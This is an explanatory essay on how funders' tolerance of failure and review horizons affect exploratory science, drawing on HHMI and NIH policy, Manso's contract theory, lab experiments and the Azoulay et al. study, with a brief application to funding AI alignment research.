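# Failure Tolerance and Long Review Horizons in Research Funding, and What They Imply for AI Alignment

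## What do failure tolerance and long review horizons mean in practice?

Failure tolerance means continuing to support a researcher or project after poor early results. The review horizon is the time between the start of funding and the review that decides whether it continues. Two American funders of biomedical research differ sharply on both. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private organisation, appoints scientists to long renewable terms and lets them choose what to study. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, mostly pays for defined projects, and scientists whose grants run out have to compete for new ones. Economists have compared the two groups of scientists to see whether longer horizons and more tolerance of failure produce more breakthroughs. Funders of speculative AI safety research face a similar choice.

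### Capecchi's 1980 application

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, sent NIH an application that described three projects. Two built on work he had already done, and the reviewers liked them. In the third, he proposed developing gene targeting, which means putting a piece of DNA into a living mammalian cell to change the matching stretch of the cell's own genome. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), a study of HHMI, opens with this case and reports that the reviewers were unanimously negative about the third project. NIH funded the application anyway, but strongly recommended that Capecchi drop that project.

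The objection was reasonable, because the new DNA would have to find a single matching sequence in an entire genome, and the reviewers thought the odds of that were tiny. Capecchi was more hopeful because of his earlier experiments. Since 1977 he had been injecting DNA into cell nuclei with very fine glass needles, and he had noticed that the injected copies always ended up joined head to tail. His laboratory traced this to homologous recombination, the process by which cells swap matching stretches of DNA. Mammalian cells therefore already had the machinery he needed, as Capecchi explains in *Gene Targeting*. In Adam Smith's interview *Mario R. Capecchi* (2007), he said he expected successes to be rare and planned to make the test sensitive enough to catch them.

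Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third project, gene targeting. Economists call this exploration, trying an approach whose prospects are unknown, as opposed to exploitation, repeating one whose prospects are known, as his two safe projects did. Good Science Project's *Why Science Funders Should Try to Learn from Past Experience* quotes him calling the decision "a big gamble", because he had four years to produce strong data before his NIH money ended. By 1984 he was confident that targeting worked in cultured cells. The reviewers of his next application began their critique with "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice". Work in mice followed, and in 2007 he shared the Nobel Prize with Oliver Smithies and Martin Evans.

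NIH money paid for the gamble, so this is only partly a story against NIH, although people usually tell it that way. Berg (2007), in *Statement from Jeremy M. Berg*, pointed out that the NIH institute he directed had supported Capecchi since 1968 and Smithies since 1973, with nearly $20 million between them. Accounts differ on what NIH approved in 1980. Capecchi wrote that reviewers "soundly rejected" the gene-targeting part, while the University of Utah's *Capecchi Wins 2007 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* reports that he received money for all the projects. Either way, he spent the grant on the work NIH had advised against, and NIH renewed his funding when the work succeeded. The writer Tim Harford reports, in an extract from his book *Adapt*, that Britain's Medical Research Council flatly refused Evans money for a similar attempt.

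So in practice Capecchi had room to change direction, but he had no protection if the experiments failed. He was also lucky that the project could produce a convincing partial result, in cultured cells, within one grant period. James Rothman, who won a Nobel Prize in 2013, took longer. Good Science Project quotes him recalling "five years of failure" before the first sign of success, so a strict review in year four would have found no results to justify renewal.

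Such cases are a biased sample, because scientists who made the same bet and had no data after four years do not write Nobel autobiographies. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the Capecchi story might be atypical.

### Four provisions that usually travel together

The tolerance of failure that people praise in HHMI consists of four provisions, and a funder can adopt any one of them without the others.

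**Length of term** determines when a grant is first reviewed, but not how strict the review is. A seven-year grant that ends in a very strict review has a long horizon but little tolerance for failure.

**Leniency at the first review** concerns what reviewers accept as grounds for renewal. HHMI investigators who came up for their first renewal in the 1990s believed that the panel mainly wanted to see new projects with uncertain payoffs and cared less about achievements. Still, Azoulay and colleagues found that 15.5% of the scientists HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 lost their appointment after the first term, and 28.3% of the remainder did after the second. Harford therefore overstates the leniency when he describes the first renewal as automatic for anyone who shows convincing signs of effort.

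**A soft landing** is funding that continues for a limited time after a researcher fails a review. It reduces the harm of failing but not the chance of it. An HHMI investigator typically leads a group of 10 to 25 students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians, and if the money stops overnight, the laboratory may have to close before the investigator can find another funder.

**Freedom to change direction** depends on whether the funder is paying for a person or for a project. It matters long before any review. A researcher funded as a person can drop an idea that proves unworkable after eight months and move to a better one, while the holder of a project grant may feel bound to finish what the application described. In The Cancer Letter's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute Seeks up to 25 New Researchers* (2014), Erin O'Shea, then a senior HHMI official, described this flexibility as a main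 attraction of the programme because it helps people enter new scientific areas.

The four also differ in cost. A long grant term ties up money for every grantee, while a soft landing costs money only when a researcher fails. Freedom to change direction needs no extra budget, but the funder gives up the power to hold a scientist to a plan.

### The rules at HHMI and NIH, then and now

The table compares the terms of the R01, the NIH's standard project grant, with those of HHMI funding, both in the period Azoulay and colleagues studied and today.

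| | HHMI, 1990s | R01, 1990s and 2000s | HHMI now | R01 now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of term | Three, five or seven years, by academic rank | Three to five years | Seven years | Up to five years, often four or five |
| First review | Lenient | Same as any other review | Scientific review; a pass renews the term | Open competition for a further period |
| After a failed review | Two more years of funding | Funding stops | Two more years of funding | Funding stops |
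| Direction of research | The scientist's choice | The project in the application | The scientist's choice | The project in the application |

In the 1990s, the length of an HHMI appointment depended on the scientist's rank at the home university. Assistant professors got three years, associate professors five and full professors seven; 70% of the 1993–1995 group had five-year appointments. For renewal, investigators submitted their five most notable papers and a short research proposal, then defended their work in person before a panel of eminent scientists from outside HHMI. The review took six weeks. These scientists published a median of 25 papers in their first five years, so the five-paper limit let them omit most of their work, including whatever had been unsuccessful. NIH took at least three months to review an application and expected a nearly exhaustive list of accomplishments.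 Its panels also tended to insist on preliminary results, which pushed applicants to propose work that was already well advanced.

HHMI has since lengthened its terms. Its 2014 competition offered five years, but in 2018 it moved to seven, with about $8 million for each scientist, according to Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter*. Investigators who joined in 2024 receive roughly $11 million over seven years, according to Harvard Medical School, and HHMI says the term can be renewed indefinitely, pending successful review. The current terms don't show whether reviewers are still lenient at the first review, because that leniency was a habit of reviewers.

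By contrast, HHMI's *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options* describes the soft landing in detail. A scientist who fails a review keeps full salary and an unchanged laboratory budget for two years. One who wants to leave sooner can ask HHMI to give the university what it would still have paid, up to $1.5 million. Investigators who have already passed two reviews can instead skip the next one and ask for a final, non-renewable period of up to five years. They have to ask at least a year before the review and cannot withdraw the request. If they choose the review and fail it, they get the standard two years. If only the years of funding up to the next review are counted, taking the review is the better choice for anyone who puts their chance of passing above 60%.

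Funding investigators for two years after they are turned away is fairly cheap for HHMI. At the present rate, it costs about $3 million per investigator. If panels still turned away 15% of investigators at the first review, this would add roughly half a million dollars to the expected cost of an $11 million appointment.

The R01's formal terms have changed less. NIH's *Research Project (R01)* defines the grant as support for a "discrete, specified, circumscribed project", paid in one to five budget periods, normally of twelve months each. Individual institutes set their own limits. NHLBI, the heart, lung and blood institute, funds most investigator-initiated R01s for up to four years. When the project period ends, the holder has to compete for another.

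NIH pays grants in yearly instalments, which legally come close to yearly reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026) explains that NIH has no obligation to pay beyond the current budget period, and that continuation depends on satisfactory progress and available funds. Until recently, a scientist could still treat a five-year R01 as five years of funding, because NIH renewed most grants through to the end and terminated fewer than six midstream between 2012 and January 2025. That assumption is less safe now. By April 10, 2026, the government had terminated 1,392 NIH awards with $539 million still unspent, although NIH later reinstated many of the grants it had cut off or paused.

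In 2025 NIH also began paying for more grants in full at the outset. A scientist with such a grant no longer depends on next year's appropriation, but each award uses more of this year's budget. The success rate for research project applications fell from 19% in fiscal year 2024 to 13% in 2025 on similar total funding, partly because of this change and partly because applications rose by 13%. Congress then capped the practice at its 2025 level. Any funder with a fixed budget can start fewer new projects if it commits to each one for longer.

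The two systems differ in funding as well as in tolerance for failure. An HHMI investigator now costs about $1.6 million a year, including salary, while the average R01 in 2007 paid $225,000 a year in direct costs. The figures are from different years and cover different things, but the gap is wide enough that money could explain much of why HHMI laboratories produce better science.

### The early-kill model

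The rival policy is an early-kill model. The funder accepts that most new ideas fail and wants to find out quickly which ones, so it starts many projects and stops most of them at an early review. Suppose a foundation can afford seventy researcher-years. It can appoint ten people for seven years each, or it can start forty people for one year and fund the five who look best for six more. Both plans cost the same, but the second tries four times as many ideas.

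Its advantage comes from the abandonment option, the value a funder gets from being free to stop paying after bad news. A funder that commits gives up this freedom by making a binding promise to keep paying even if it later prefers to stop. HHMI's two-year phase-out is a small commitment of this kind, since the institute keeps paying after its own panel has advised against renewal.

The R01 is stricter than an HHMI appointment, but NIH rejects proposals before the work starts, and until 2025 it almost never stopped a project midway, so the R01 is not an early-kill grant. An early-kill funder accepts far more projects and then stops many of them early. Gene targeting might have had an easier start under such a policy, because reviewers could have given it a year of funding without believing it would work. But the funder would probably have stopped it in 1981, three years before Capecchi was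 confident that it worked. Whether early stopping leads to more breakthroughs than it prevents therefore depends heavily on how much a reviewer can tell after a year.

### The choice for funders of alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Some of it gives a measurable answer within weeks, as when a team changes how it trains a model and measures whether the model misleads its users less often. Other work consists of research agendas, which pursue one problem or approach for years, and the more theoretical of these can go a long time without a result that an outsider could grade. Someone deciding whether to renew such an agenda knows about as much as the NIH panel knew about gene targeting in 1980, which is an argument for patience. AI timelines, which are estimates of how long AI will take to reach a given level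 of capability, are disputed, but the shorter ones are an argument for haste. If they are right, a seven-year appointment made today would end after the systems it was supposed to make safe were already in use.

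## Why would protection from early failure make researchers explore?

Economists have found two reasons for a funder to keep paying researchers after a poor result, even though this seems to remove a reason to work hard. First, early results in risky work depend so heavily on luck that they are a poor measure of effort. Second, researchers who expect a penalty for failing can avoid the penalty by repeating what already works. Both arguments come from principal–agent theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party should pay another whose work it cannot fully observe. Most of this literature is about firms and their employees, but it can also apply to funders and researchers.

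### Noisy results deserve less weight

Holmström (1988), in *Agency Costs and Innovation*, considered a worker whose output is the sum of effort and a random error. The employer sees the output but not the effort. To get more effort, the employer has to tie pay to output. But then the worker's income also depends on luck, and a worker who dislikes risk will want compensation for that. The best contract is a compromise, a fixed salary plus a share of the output:

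share = 1 / (1 + *rcv*)

Here *r* measures how much the worker dislikes risk, *c* how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome, and *v* the variance of the random error. If *r* and *c* are both 1, the share should be one half for a project with a variance of 1 and one tenth for a project with a variance of 9. Innovative projects have high variance, so their results should affect pay only weakly, which is all that tolerance for failure means in this model.

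Weaker rewards also reduce effort, so Holmström paired tolerance for failure with closer monitoring. He found that employers should place tighter limits on a person's other activities when the main task is harder to measure. HHMI tolerates failure and also lets researchers choose their own direction, so Holmström's argument supports only part of what HHMI does.

His model also has no learning. In *Incentives for Innovation*, a survey of the field, Ederer and Manso point out that a worker in such models never discovers how good an approach is and cannot switch after a bad start. A steady salary protects this worker from bad luck but gives no particular reason to try something new.

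### Manso's model: a known method and a new one

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) treats the problem as mainly one of learning. In its model, research lasts two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period, the researcher can use a known method, try a new one, or shirk, which means doing no real work and succeeding only occasionally. The known method has a fixed chance of success. The new method's estimated chance starts lower but rises above the known method's after one success.

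The funder sees whether each period ended in success but not what the researcher did, so it can pay only for results, not for trying the new method. It also cannot fine the researcher, because payments cannot fall below zero. Both sides care only about average payoffs, so the risk aversion that drives Holmström's result has no role here.

Suppose the known method succeeds with probability *k* = 0.5. The new method starts at *n* = 0.45 and rises to *s* = 0.7 after a success. After a failure, the estimate for the new method falls to about 0.25. A sensible explorer therefore tries the new method first, keeps it if it works and otherwise returns to the known one. The expected number of successes over the two periods is

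*n* + *ns* + (1 − *n*)*k* = 0.45 + 0.315 + 0.275 = 1.04

Using the known method twice gives 2*k* = 1.00. The explorer gives up 0.05 of a success in the first period but gains 0.09 in the second, because the explorer learned in the first period which method to use.

Exploration can therefore be worthwhile even when the new method looks worse at the outset. The lowest starting probability at which it breaks even is

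*n* = *k* / (1 + *s* − *k*) = 0.5 / 1.2 ≈ 0.417

Below that, two periods are too short to make up for the loss from trying. With more periods, the researcher could use the discovery for longer, so the break-even point would be lower.

### Why early success should earn nothing

A researcher who plays safe and one who explores can produce the same results, so a funder cannot always tell from the results who explored. The best payments are therefore those that an explorer is more likely to receive than anyone else.

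A bonus for early success fails this test. A $100 bonus is worth $50 on average to a researcher who uses the known method and $45 to one who tries the new one. In symbols, a bonus *b* is worth *kb* to the first and *nb* to the second, where *n* is smaller than *k*.

The funder does better to pay the bonus only if a second success follows the first. If it raises the bonus to *b*/*s*, or about $143, the explorer still expects *ns* × *b*/*s* = *nb*, which is $45. The researcher who plays safe now expects *k*² × *b*/*s*, or about $36. Playing safe becomes less attractive because a second success is more likely for someone who has found a better method.

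The funder also has to reward success that follows an early failure. By then the explorer has gone back to the known method, so the reward only has to make working more attractive than shirking.

That leaves early failure. An explorer fails at first with probability 0.55 and a researcher who plays safe with probability 0.50, so a payment for failure does favour the explorer slightly. It also attracts shirkers, who fail more often than anyone. Manso's answer depends on how strongly a failure suggests that the researcher explored, compared with how strongly two successes do. He calls exploration radical if

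(1 − *n*) / (1 − *k*) ≥ *ns* / *k*²

and moderate otherwise. The left side is the explorer's chance of an early failure divided by that of a researcher who plays safe. The right side is the same ratio for two successes in a row. In the example, the ratios are 1.10 and 1.26, so exploration is moderate. Two successes are better evidence of exploration, and the funder should pay nothing for failure.

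In Manso's own illustrations, the new method is less promising, starting at 0.30 and also rising to 0.7. The ratio is then 1.40 for an early failure and 0.84 for two successes, so early failure now suggests that the researcher explored, and two successes are more typical of someone who played safe. It can then be best to pay for early failure, as long as the reward for two successes is large enough to discourage shirking.

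The table shows the cheapest contracts that Manso's formulas give for the two cases. It assumes that either method takes the researcher one unit of effort per period and that a researcher who shirks succeeds a quarter of the time. Payments are totals over both periods, measured in the same units of effort.

| Results | New method starts at 0.45 (moderate) | New method starts at 0.30 (radical) |
|---|---|---|
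| Success, then success | 7.4 | 13.3 |
| Success, then failure | 0 | 0 |
| Failure, then success | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Failure, then failure | 0 | 0.7 |

In both columns, a researcher who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails, although each succeeds once. In the radical case, even a researcher who fails twice earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

In the moderate case, a funder could also get researchers to explore by paying 4 units for every success, whenever it came. This would cost 4.2 units on average, against 3.4 for the contract in the table, so delaying the reward makes exploration cheaper but isn't necessary. In the radical case, no flat rate per success would work, because a researcher who explores expects fewer successes than one who plays safe.

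That last point limits the case for rewarding failure. When the known method works exactly half the time, lowering the new method's starting probability of success makes exploration radical at the same point where it stops being worthwhile over two periods, which is 0.417 in the example. A new method that starts at 0.30 yields 0.86 expected successes, compared with 1.00 for the known method. Exploration can be both radical and worthwhile within two periods only if the known method succeeds more than half the time. If the known method succeeds 80% of the time and the new one starts at 75% and rises to 95%, exploration is radical and yields 1.66 expected successes, compared with 1.60 for the known method.

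Otherwise, a funder should pay for early failure only if it gains something besides the number of successes over two periods. Manso mentions one such gain, that a whole team can use what one member discovers. A breakthrough may also be worth far more than a routine success. But Manso notes that if the new method can produce a spectacular success immediately, the best contract may reward that early success.

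### Commitment and feedback

Most of the explorer's reward comes late, so the explorer has to trust the funder to pay it. If the funder can't commit beyond the current period, then after an early success it will offer just enough to keep the researcher working, which in the moderate case is 2.2 units instead of 7.4. A researcher who foresees this will explore only if rewarded in the first period. But rewarding early success encourages researchers to use the known method, and rewarding early failure encourages them to shirk. With the figures in the table, no series of one-period contracts would lead to exploration in either case. If the funder wants only the known method, short contracts work as well as long ones.

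This is an argument for commitment, and a long grant provides commitment only if the researcher believes the later payments will arrive. A multi-year award that the funder can cancel every year is closer to a series of short contracts.

Exploration also requires feedback. Without news of the first result, the researcher has to choose both methods in advance. Trying the new method twice then yields 0.90 expected successes, and trying it once before returning to the known method yields 0.95. Both are worse than using the known method twice, because exploring helps only if the researcher can react to the first result. Manso was thinking of cases where the funder can judge a result better than the person who produced it, as when a venture capitalist knows more than an entrepreneur about what will sell. A laboratory scientist usually learns that an experiment has failed before any reviewer does,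 so useful feedback would concern whether a result matters, which experienced reviewers may be able to judge. In the model, advice helps exploration if it carries no punishment, so a funder with a long review horizon can still give such advice before the review.

### When the threat of termination helps

Manso's result on termination depends on what the funder wants, although people often cite his paper as a general case against stopping researchers early. If the funder wants the known method, it should dismiss people who fail sooner than the expected value of their future work would justify. If it wants exploration, the threat of dismissal can help or hinder, depending on what the researcher would otherwise do.

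By the figures in the table, a researcher who fails in the first period and stays on expects to earn 2 units in the second for 1 unit of effort, a gain of 1. Dismissing everyone who fails takes that gain away. On average, shirkers lose the most, because they fail 75% of the time, and researchers who play safe lose the least, because they fail 50% of the time. Explorers fail 55% of the time in the moderate case and 70% in the radical one, so their expected loss falls in between.

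The threat therefore makes exploring more attractive compared with shirking but less attractive compared with playing safe. It lets the funder pay less for exploration if the main worry is that people will do nothing, but it makes exploration more expensive if the main worry is that they will stick to safe work, and this harm grows as the new method becomes more radical. In the radical case, the threat improves the payoff from exploring by only 0.05 units relative to shirking and reduces it by 0.20 relative to playing safe.

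Manso finds that when the problem is researchers playing safe, the funder should sometimes keep a researcher after a failure even though, looking only at the future, it would save money by stopping. He calls this excessive continuation. Researchers who expect it are more willing to take the risk in the first place. Excessive continuation can be the right choice even for moderate exploration, where the best contract pays nothing for the failure itself. Manso uses it to explain academic tenure and the protected years that universities give researchers before the tenure decision.

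In 1980, for example, Capecchi's alternative to gene targeting was safe work, and nobody suspected that he would do nothing. In the model, protection is the better policy for a scientist like that. A stricter policy would be better for a programme whose grantees might neglect the funded work altogether. A funder that must choose among many projects has another reason to stop some of them, which the model leaves out because it includes only one researcher.

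### What the funder can observe

This argument assumes that the funder sees only results. Manso notes that if the funder also has evidence of what the researcher did, it should use that too, and rely on it more the more accurate it is. The funder would still have reason to tie rewards to results unless it could observe the work perfectly. Research funders can observe some of the work, since they can read proposals and ask what a laboratory has tried. Investigators believed the HHMI panels of the 1990s were looking mainly for new and uncertain projects, so the panels were in effect rewarding exploration directly. A panel that can do this has less need to treat failure as a sign of exploration.

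Funders may also see less than Manso assumes, because researchers can keep intermediate findings to themselves. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) studies a researcher who can shirk and can also delay reporting a finding. Generous rewards for interim reports create problems because they affect both when researchers work and when they report. The paper finds that the best contract does not need to use interim reports. In that setting, an early review gives the funder no additional control over the researcher's effort.

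The advice to delay rewards is also less general than the advice to protect people from failure. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), the funder and the researcher both want success as soon as possible, and the contract has to influence how the researcher works, not whether they work at all. The best contract in that case puts the stronger rewards at the start. Delaying rewards, as Manso proposes, makes sense when early success is a sign of playing safe, but there is less reason to do so when a quick solution is simply a better one.

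### The lemonade-stand experiment

Ederer and Manso (2013) tested these ideas in a laboratory at Harvard Business School in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*. Each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing from more than six million combinations of location, price, lemonade colour, sugar content and lemon content. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a decent strategy for the business district and mentioned never having tried another location. The best location was the school, but it required a very different recipe and price, so a participant who moved there without changing the product would earn less at first.

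Ederer and Manso randomly assigned participants to different pay schemes. In the first three groups, 51 people received a fixed wage for each round, 46 received half of their profits from all 20 rounds, and 47 received half of their profits from only the last ten. Under this last scheme, which they call the exploration contract, early failure did not reduce participants' pay, and late success increased it.

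| | Fixed wage | Share of all profits | Share of late profits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the school in the final round | 60% | 40% | Over 80% |
| Choices outside the business district, rounds 1–10 | 60% | 51% | 82% |
| Average profit per round, in experimental currency | 102 | 96 | 111 |

People who earned a share of all profits mostly adjusted the old manager's recipe. People on a fixed wage, like those on the exploration contract, lost nothing by failing early, but they searched less carefully than the exploration group. They spent about 24 seconds on each decision, compared with 31 for the exploration group, and only 55% kept good notes on what they had tried, compared with 82%. The fixed wage gave the fullest protection from failure in the experiment. People on it reached the school more often than those who shared in all profits, but the difference was only weakly significant. Protection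 worked best when combined with a reward for eventually finding something good.

People might also have taken the contract as a hint that exploring was wise. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 people both performance-based schemes and used a die roll to determine which one applied. The gap remained, with 69% of those on the exploration contract finishing at the school, compared with 39% of those paid a share of all profits.

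Two further groups had the exploration contract, but a participant's game ended after ten rounds if their profits had fallen below a threshold. In one of these groups, people whose game ended early received 250 units. During the first ten rounds, people chose a location outside the business district 47% of the time without this payment and 59% of the time with it, compared with 82% when there was no threat of termination. Among those who continued past round ten, 45% of the group without the payment and 65% of the group with it finished at the school. These percentages exclude people whose game ended early. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone at the ten-round mark, the advantage of the payment was no longer statistically significant, although both groups still did worse than people who faced no threat.

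The termination result also depends on how low Ederer and Manso set the threshold. People could reach it without leaving the business district, so playing safe was a reliable way to avoid termination. Manso's model predicts that the threat of termination does harm in this situation. The experiment did not test a threshold that people could pass only by exploring, or a group whose main temptation was to do nothing.

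A smaller experiment with 30 people followed the two-period model more closely. Participants could stay at home, dig in a familiar mountain that yielded gold half the time, or try an unexplored mountain that had a known chance of being rich. A rich mountain always yielded gold and a poor one never did. When the chance was 35%, exploring first gave an expected 1.025 finds over the two periods, compared with 1.00 for staying with the familiar mountain. Under the exploration contract, 24 of the 30 tried the new mountain first, compared with nine when they were paid a 10% share of all the gold and three when they were paid a fixed wage.

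Paying participants a larger share of all the gold would also have worked in theory, but it would have cost the employer more. Exploring added 2.5 units of gold on average and cost the participant 0.675 units more, so a participant who cared only about average earnings would need a share of at least 27% to explore. *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, estimates that paying this much would have cut the employer's profit by about a fifth compared with the exploration contract. However, encouraging exploration is a mistake if the new approach is bad enough. When the new mountain had only a 5% chance of being rich, the employer earned more with ordinary performance pay.

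### Scientists who care about reputation and curiosity

The lemonade sellers worked for about an hour and earned around $24. They had no careers at stake and knew they had only 20 rounds. Scientists rarely earn a bonus for each discovery. They compete for reputation and the means to continue their research, and many would choose interesting problems without being paid to. These differences leave open whether Manso's argument applies to scientists.

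Reputation can have much the same effect as pay. Holmström described how managers favour projects that produce results quickly when outsiders use early results to judge their ability. They do this even if the outsiders expect it, because a manager who chose a slower project would look less able than the others. A scientist who needs publications before the next grant application is in a similar position.

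Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, show why protection suits people with such concerns. They study an adviser who privately judges how likely a project is to succeed and decides whether to recommend it. Because everyone can see a recommended project fail but not a good project that was never proposed, even an adviser who shares the organisation's aims will be too cautious.

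A bonus for success would encourage bolder advice, but most of the money would go to people who were confident enough to recommend their projects anyway. Suppose advisers' confidence in their projects is spread evenly between 20% and 80%, the organisation wants everyone above 40% to recommend theirs, and the adviser at exactly 40% needs an incentive worth $100. A success bonus would have to be $250. Because projects above the line succeed 60% of the time on average, it would cost $150 per recommendation. A payment of $167 after failure gives the same adviser the same incentive but costs only $67 per recommendation, because confident advisers rarely collect it. Lukyanov and colleagues' alternatives to cash include guaranteed continued employment and a protected period before evaluation, both of which research funders can offer.

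The result comes from a model in which advisers never shirk and know no more about their own ability than anyone else does. If they do know their own ability, they may take too many risks instead of too few. Even in the basic model, the organisation should correct the excess caution only partly, because removing the last of it would lose the organisation more than it gained.

Researchers respond to their colleagues' opinions of failure as well as to a funder's promise to tolerate it. Manso retells the case of a Bank of America team set up to test new services in 25 branches, with a target failure rate of 30%. The team failed only 10% of the time in its first year. Its leader explained that the rest of the bank would not accept the team if it failed too often. HHMI likewise could not control how other scientists judged an investigator's failures, even though it could protect the investigator's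 budget.

Scientists also differ in how much protection they need. In the lemonade experiment, people who disliked risk explored less than others when they earned a share of all profits, but under the exploration contract the difference was small and not statistically significant. *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023), a survey, found that professors who take more risks in their personal lives tend to see their research as riskier. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a funder can get bolder research by choosing bolder people as well as by protecting cautious ones.

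In Manso's model, the case for protection is weaker when researchers are curious. Curiosity makes the new method less of a burden, or even a pleasure, so a sufficiently curious researcher does not need a payment for failure to start exploring. Psychologists have also long found that rewards can get in the way of creative work. In a 1962 experiment by Sam Glucksberg, which Ederer and Manso describe in their survey, people had to fix a candle to a vertical screen using a box of thumbtacks and some matches. The solution was to use the box as a platform, and people who had been offered no reward found it faster.

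But curious scientists also need a laboratory, and losing it may hurt them more than losing income. If a failed review would take away something a scientist values at 20 units of effort, that threat lowers the appeal of the radical method relative to the safe one by 4 units, because early failure is 20 percentage points more likely. Someone who loves research may therefore choose safe projects so they can continue doing it.

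## What does the comparison of Hughes investigators with NIH grantees show?

Scientists who joined HHMI in the mid-1990s later published far more of the most highly cited papers in their fields than prize-winning scientists on NIH grants. In the final version of *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay and colleagues estimate that an HHMI appointment roughly doubled a scientist's output of papers in the top 1% by citations, which they read as support for Manso's theory. But HHMI chose its investigators for their promise and gave them more money as well as more patience, so the effect of patience alone is probably much smaller.

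### The two groups of scientists

The study follows 73 life scientists whom HHMI appointed in 1993, 1994 and 1995, and counts their papers through 2006. At the time, scientists could not apply directly, and each university could nominate only a few. HHMI's judges looked for scientists who had an independent research agenda and at least one high-impact paper written without their former mentor. They also took NIH grants as a sign that a candidate could manage a laboratory. Comparing scientists selected this way with average R01 holders would mostly show that HHMI picks good scientists.

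Azoulay and colleagues therefore used a more demanding comparison group of 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes from foundations such as Pew, Searle and Packard but did not hold HHMI appointments. Panels of established scientists award these prizes to people who have just started their own laboratories, so the winners had also impressed expert judges.

The prize winners still had weaker publication records than the HHMI scientists. On his blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón calculated from the study's tables that the HHMI scientists had 2.28 times as many top-1% papers as the prize winners before their HHMI appointments. Azoulay and colleagues made two adjustments to account for this difference.

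### How the adjustments work

The first adjustment is propensity weighting. Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's probability of getting an HHMI appointment from facts such as career age, gender, degree, type of laboratory, past NIH funding and the number of high-impact papers the scientist had published as last author, the position that biologists reserve for the head of the laboratory. A prize winner who looked much like an HHMI appointee then counts heavily in the comparison, and one who did not counts for little. If *p* is the estimated probability, the usual weight is

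weight = *p* / (1 − *p*)

A prize winner with a 50% chance of appointment counts as one person, one with a 20% chance as a quarter of a person, and one with a 5% chance as about a nineteenth. Azoulay and colleagues dropped scientists who had no counterpart in the other group, which left 69 HHMI investigators and 348 prize winners.

The second adjustment, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose an HHMI investigator goes from 1.0 top papers a year before the appointment to 1.5 after it, while similar prize winners stay at 0.8. The estimated effect is a 50% increase, and the HHMI investigator's initial lead doesn't affect it. But if the prize winners fall from 0.8 to 0.6, a drop of 25%, the HHMI investigator's expected output without the appointment also drops by 25%, to 0.75. The estimate becomes 1.5 / 0.75 = 2, a doubling, even though the investigator's output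 is the same in both cases. The estimate is therefore right only if, without HHMI, the investigators' output would have changed by the same percentage as the prize winners'.

The preferred estimates combine the two methods by comparing the change among HHMI investigators with the change among prize winners who, judging by their records, had a similar chance of being appointed.

### More papers, more hits and more flops

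The effect grows as the standard gets higher. The first two columns of the table show Ricón's unadjusted ratios of the HHMI average to the prize winners' average, and the last column shows Azoulay and colleagues' preferred estimates.

| | Ratio before appointment | Ratio over the whole career | Estimated effect of HHMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 1.31 | 1.46 | 39% more |
| Papers in the top 5% by citations | 1.76 | 2.05 | 55% more |
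| Papers in the top 1% by citations | 2.28 | 2.65 | 97% more |

The typical paper became about 1.42 times as likely to reach the top 1% (1.97 / 1.39). If HHMI had only helped people publish more papers of the same kind, all three effects would have been about 39%.

The unadjusted ratios changed much less than a reader might expect from the last column. One reason is that the career totals include papers from before the appointment, which dilute any change. By Ricón's figures, the average prize winner published about eight top-1% papers over the whole career and the average HHMI investigator about 21. If half of the prize winners' eight came before the comparison started, the HHMI group's lead in later papers would have been about 3 to 1, a third wider than its lead in earlier papers. The rest of the 97% comes from the reweighting, which replaces the average prize winner with one whose early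 record looked like an HHMI appointee's. Those prize winners did less well afterwards than their early records would have led one to expect.

The averages also rest on few people. The most successful HHMI investigator published 144 top-1% papers, roughly 9% of the total for all 73.

Manso's theory predicts more failures as well as more successes, so Azoulay and colleagues also counted flops. They defined a flop as a paper with fewer citations than its author's least cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' ages. HHMI investigators published 35% more flops than the prize winners did. Azoulay and colleagues emphasize this result because a funder that merely selects brilliant people should not get more bad papers.

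The larger number of flops among HHMI investigators is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it sounds. They published 39% more papers overall, so they would have had about 39% more flops even if each paper had kept the same chance of flopping. The actual increase was no larger than that, so they did not flop more often per paper. Still, if their work had simply been getting better, they should have flopped less often. A higher share of hits with a steady share of flops fits investigators who took more risks and also did better work, but larger laboratories alone could also explain the flops.

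### Did the direction of research change?

Azoulay and colleagues also looked at the subject keywords attached to each paper, because citations cannot show whether a scientist tried something new. Indexers at the National Library of Medicine choose these keywords from a standard list, so authors can't make old work look new by describing it in fashionable terms. HHMI investigators changed their keywords more after the appointment than prize winners did over the same period. According to Ricón's table, the overlap between their earlier and later keywords was about 18% lower. Papers in a wider range of journals also cited the investigators' work.

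The evidence that they moved to newer subjects is weaker. One measure is the age of a keyword, the time since it first appeared in the literature. The estimated effect on this measure is 0.027, which is probably a proportion. On an average keyword age of 23 years, 2.7% would be about seven months. Ricón reads the figure as 0.027 years, or about ten days, and dismisses it. Even seven months is small, and the effect was not statistically significant in the simple difference-in-differences analysis.

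A change of keywords is only a rough sign of exploration. Keywords would change when a scientist moved into a new field, as Capecchi did with gene targeting, but also when a well-funded laboratory hired a postdoctoral researcher with different interests. Azoulay and his co-authors conceded in a 2009 MIT News article about the working paper that keywords are an imperfect indicator of creativity.

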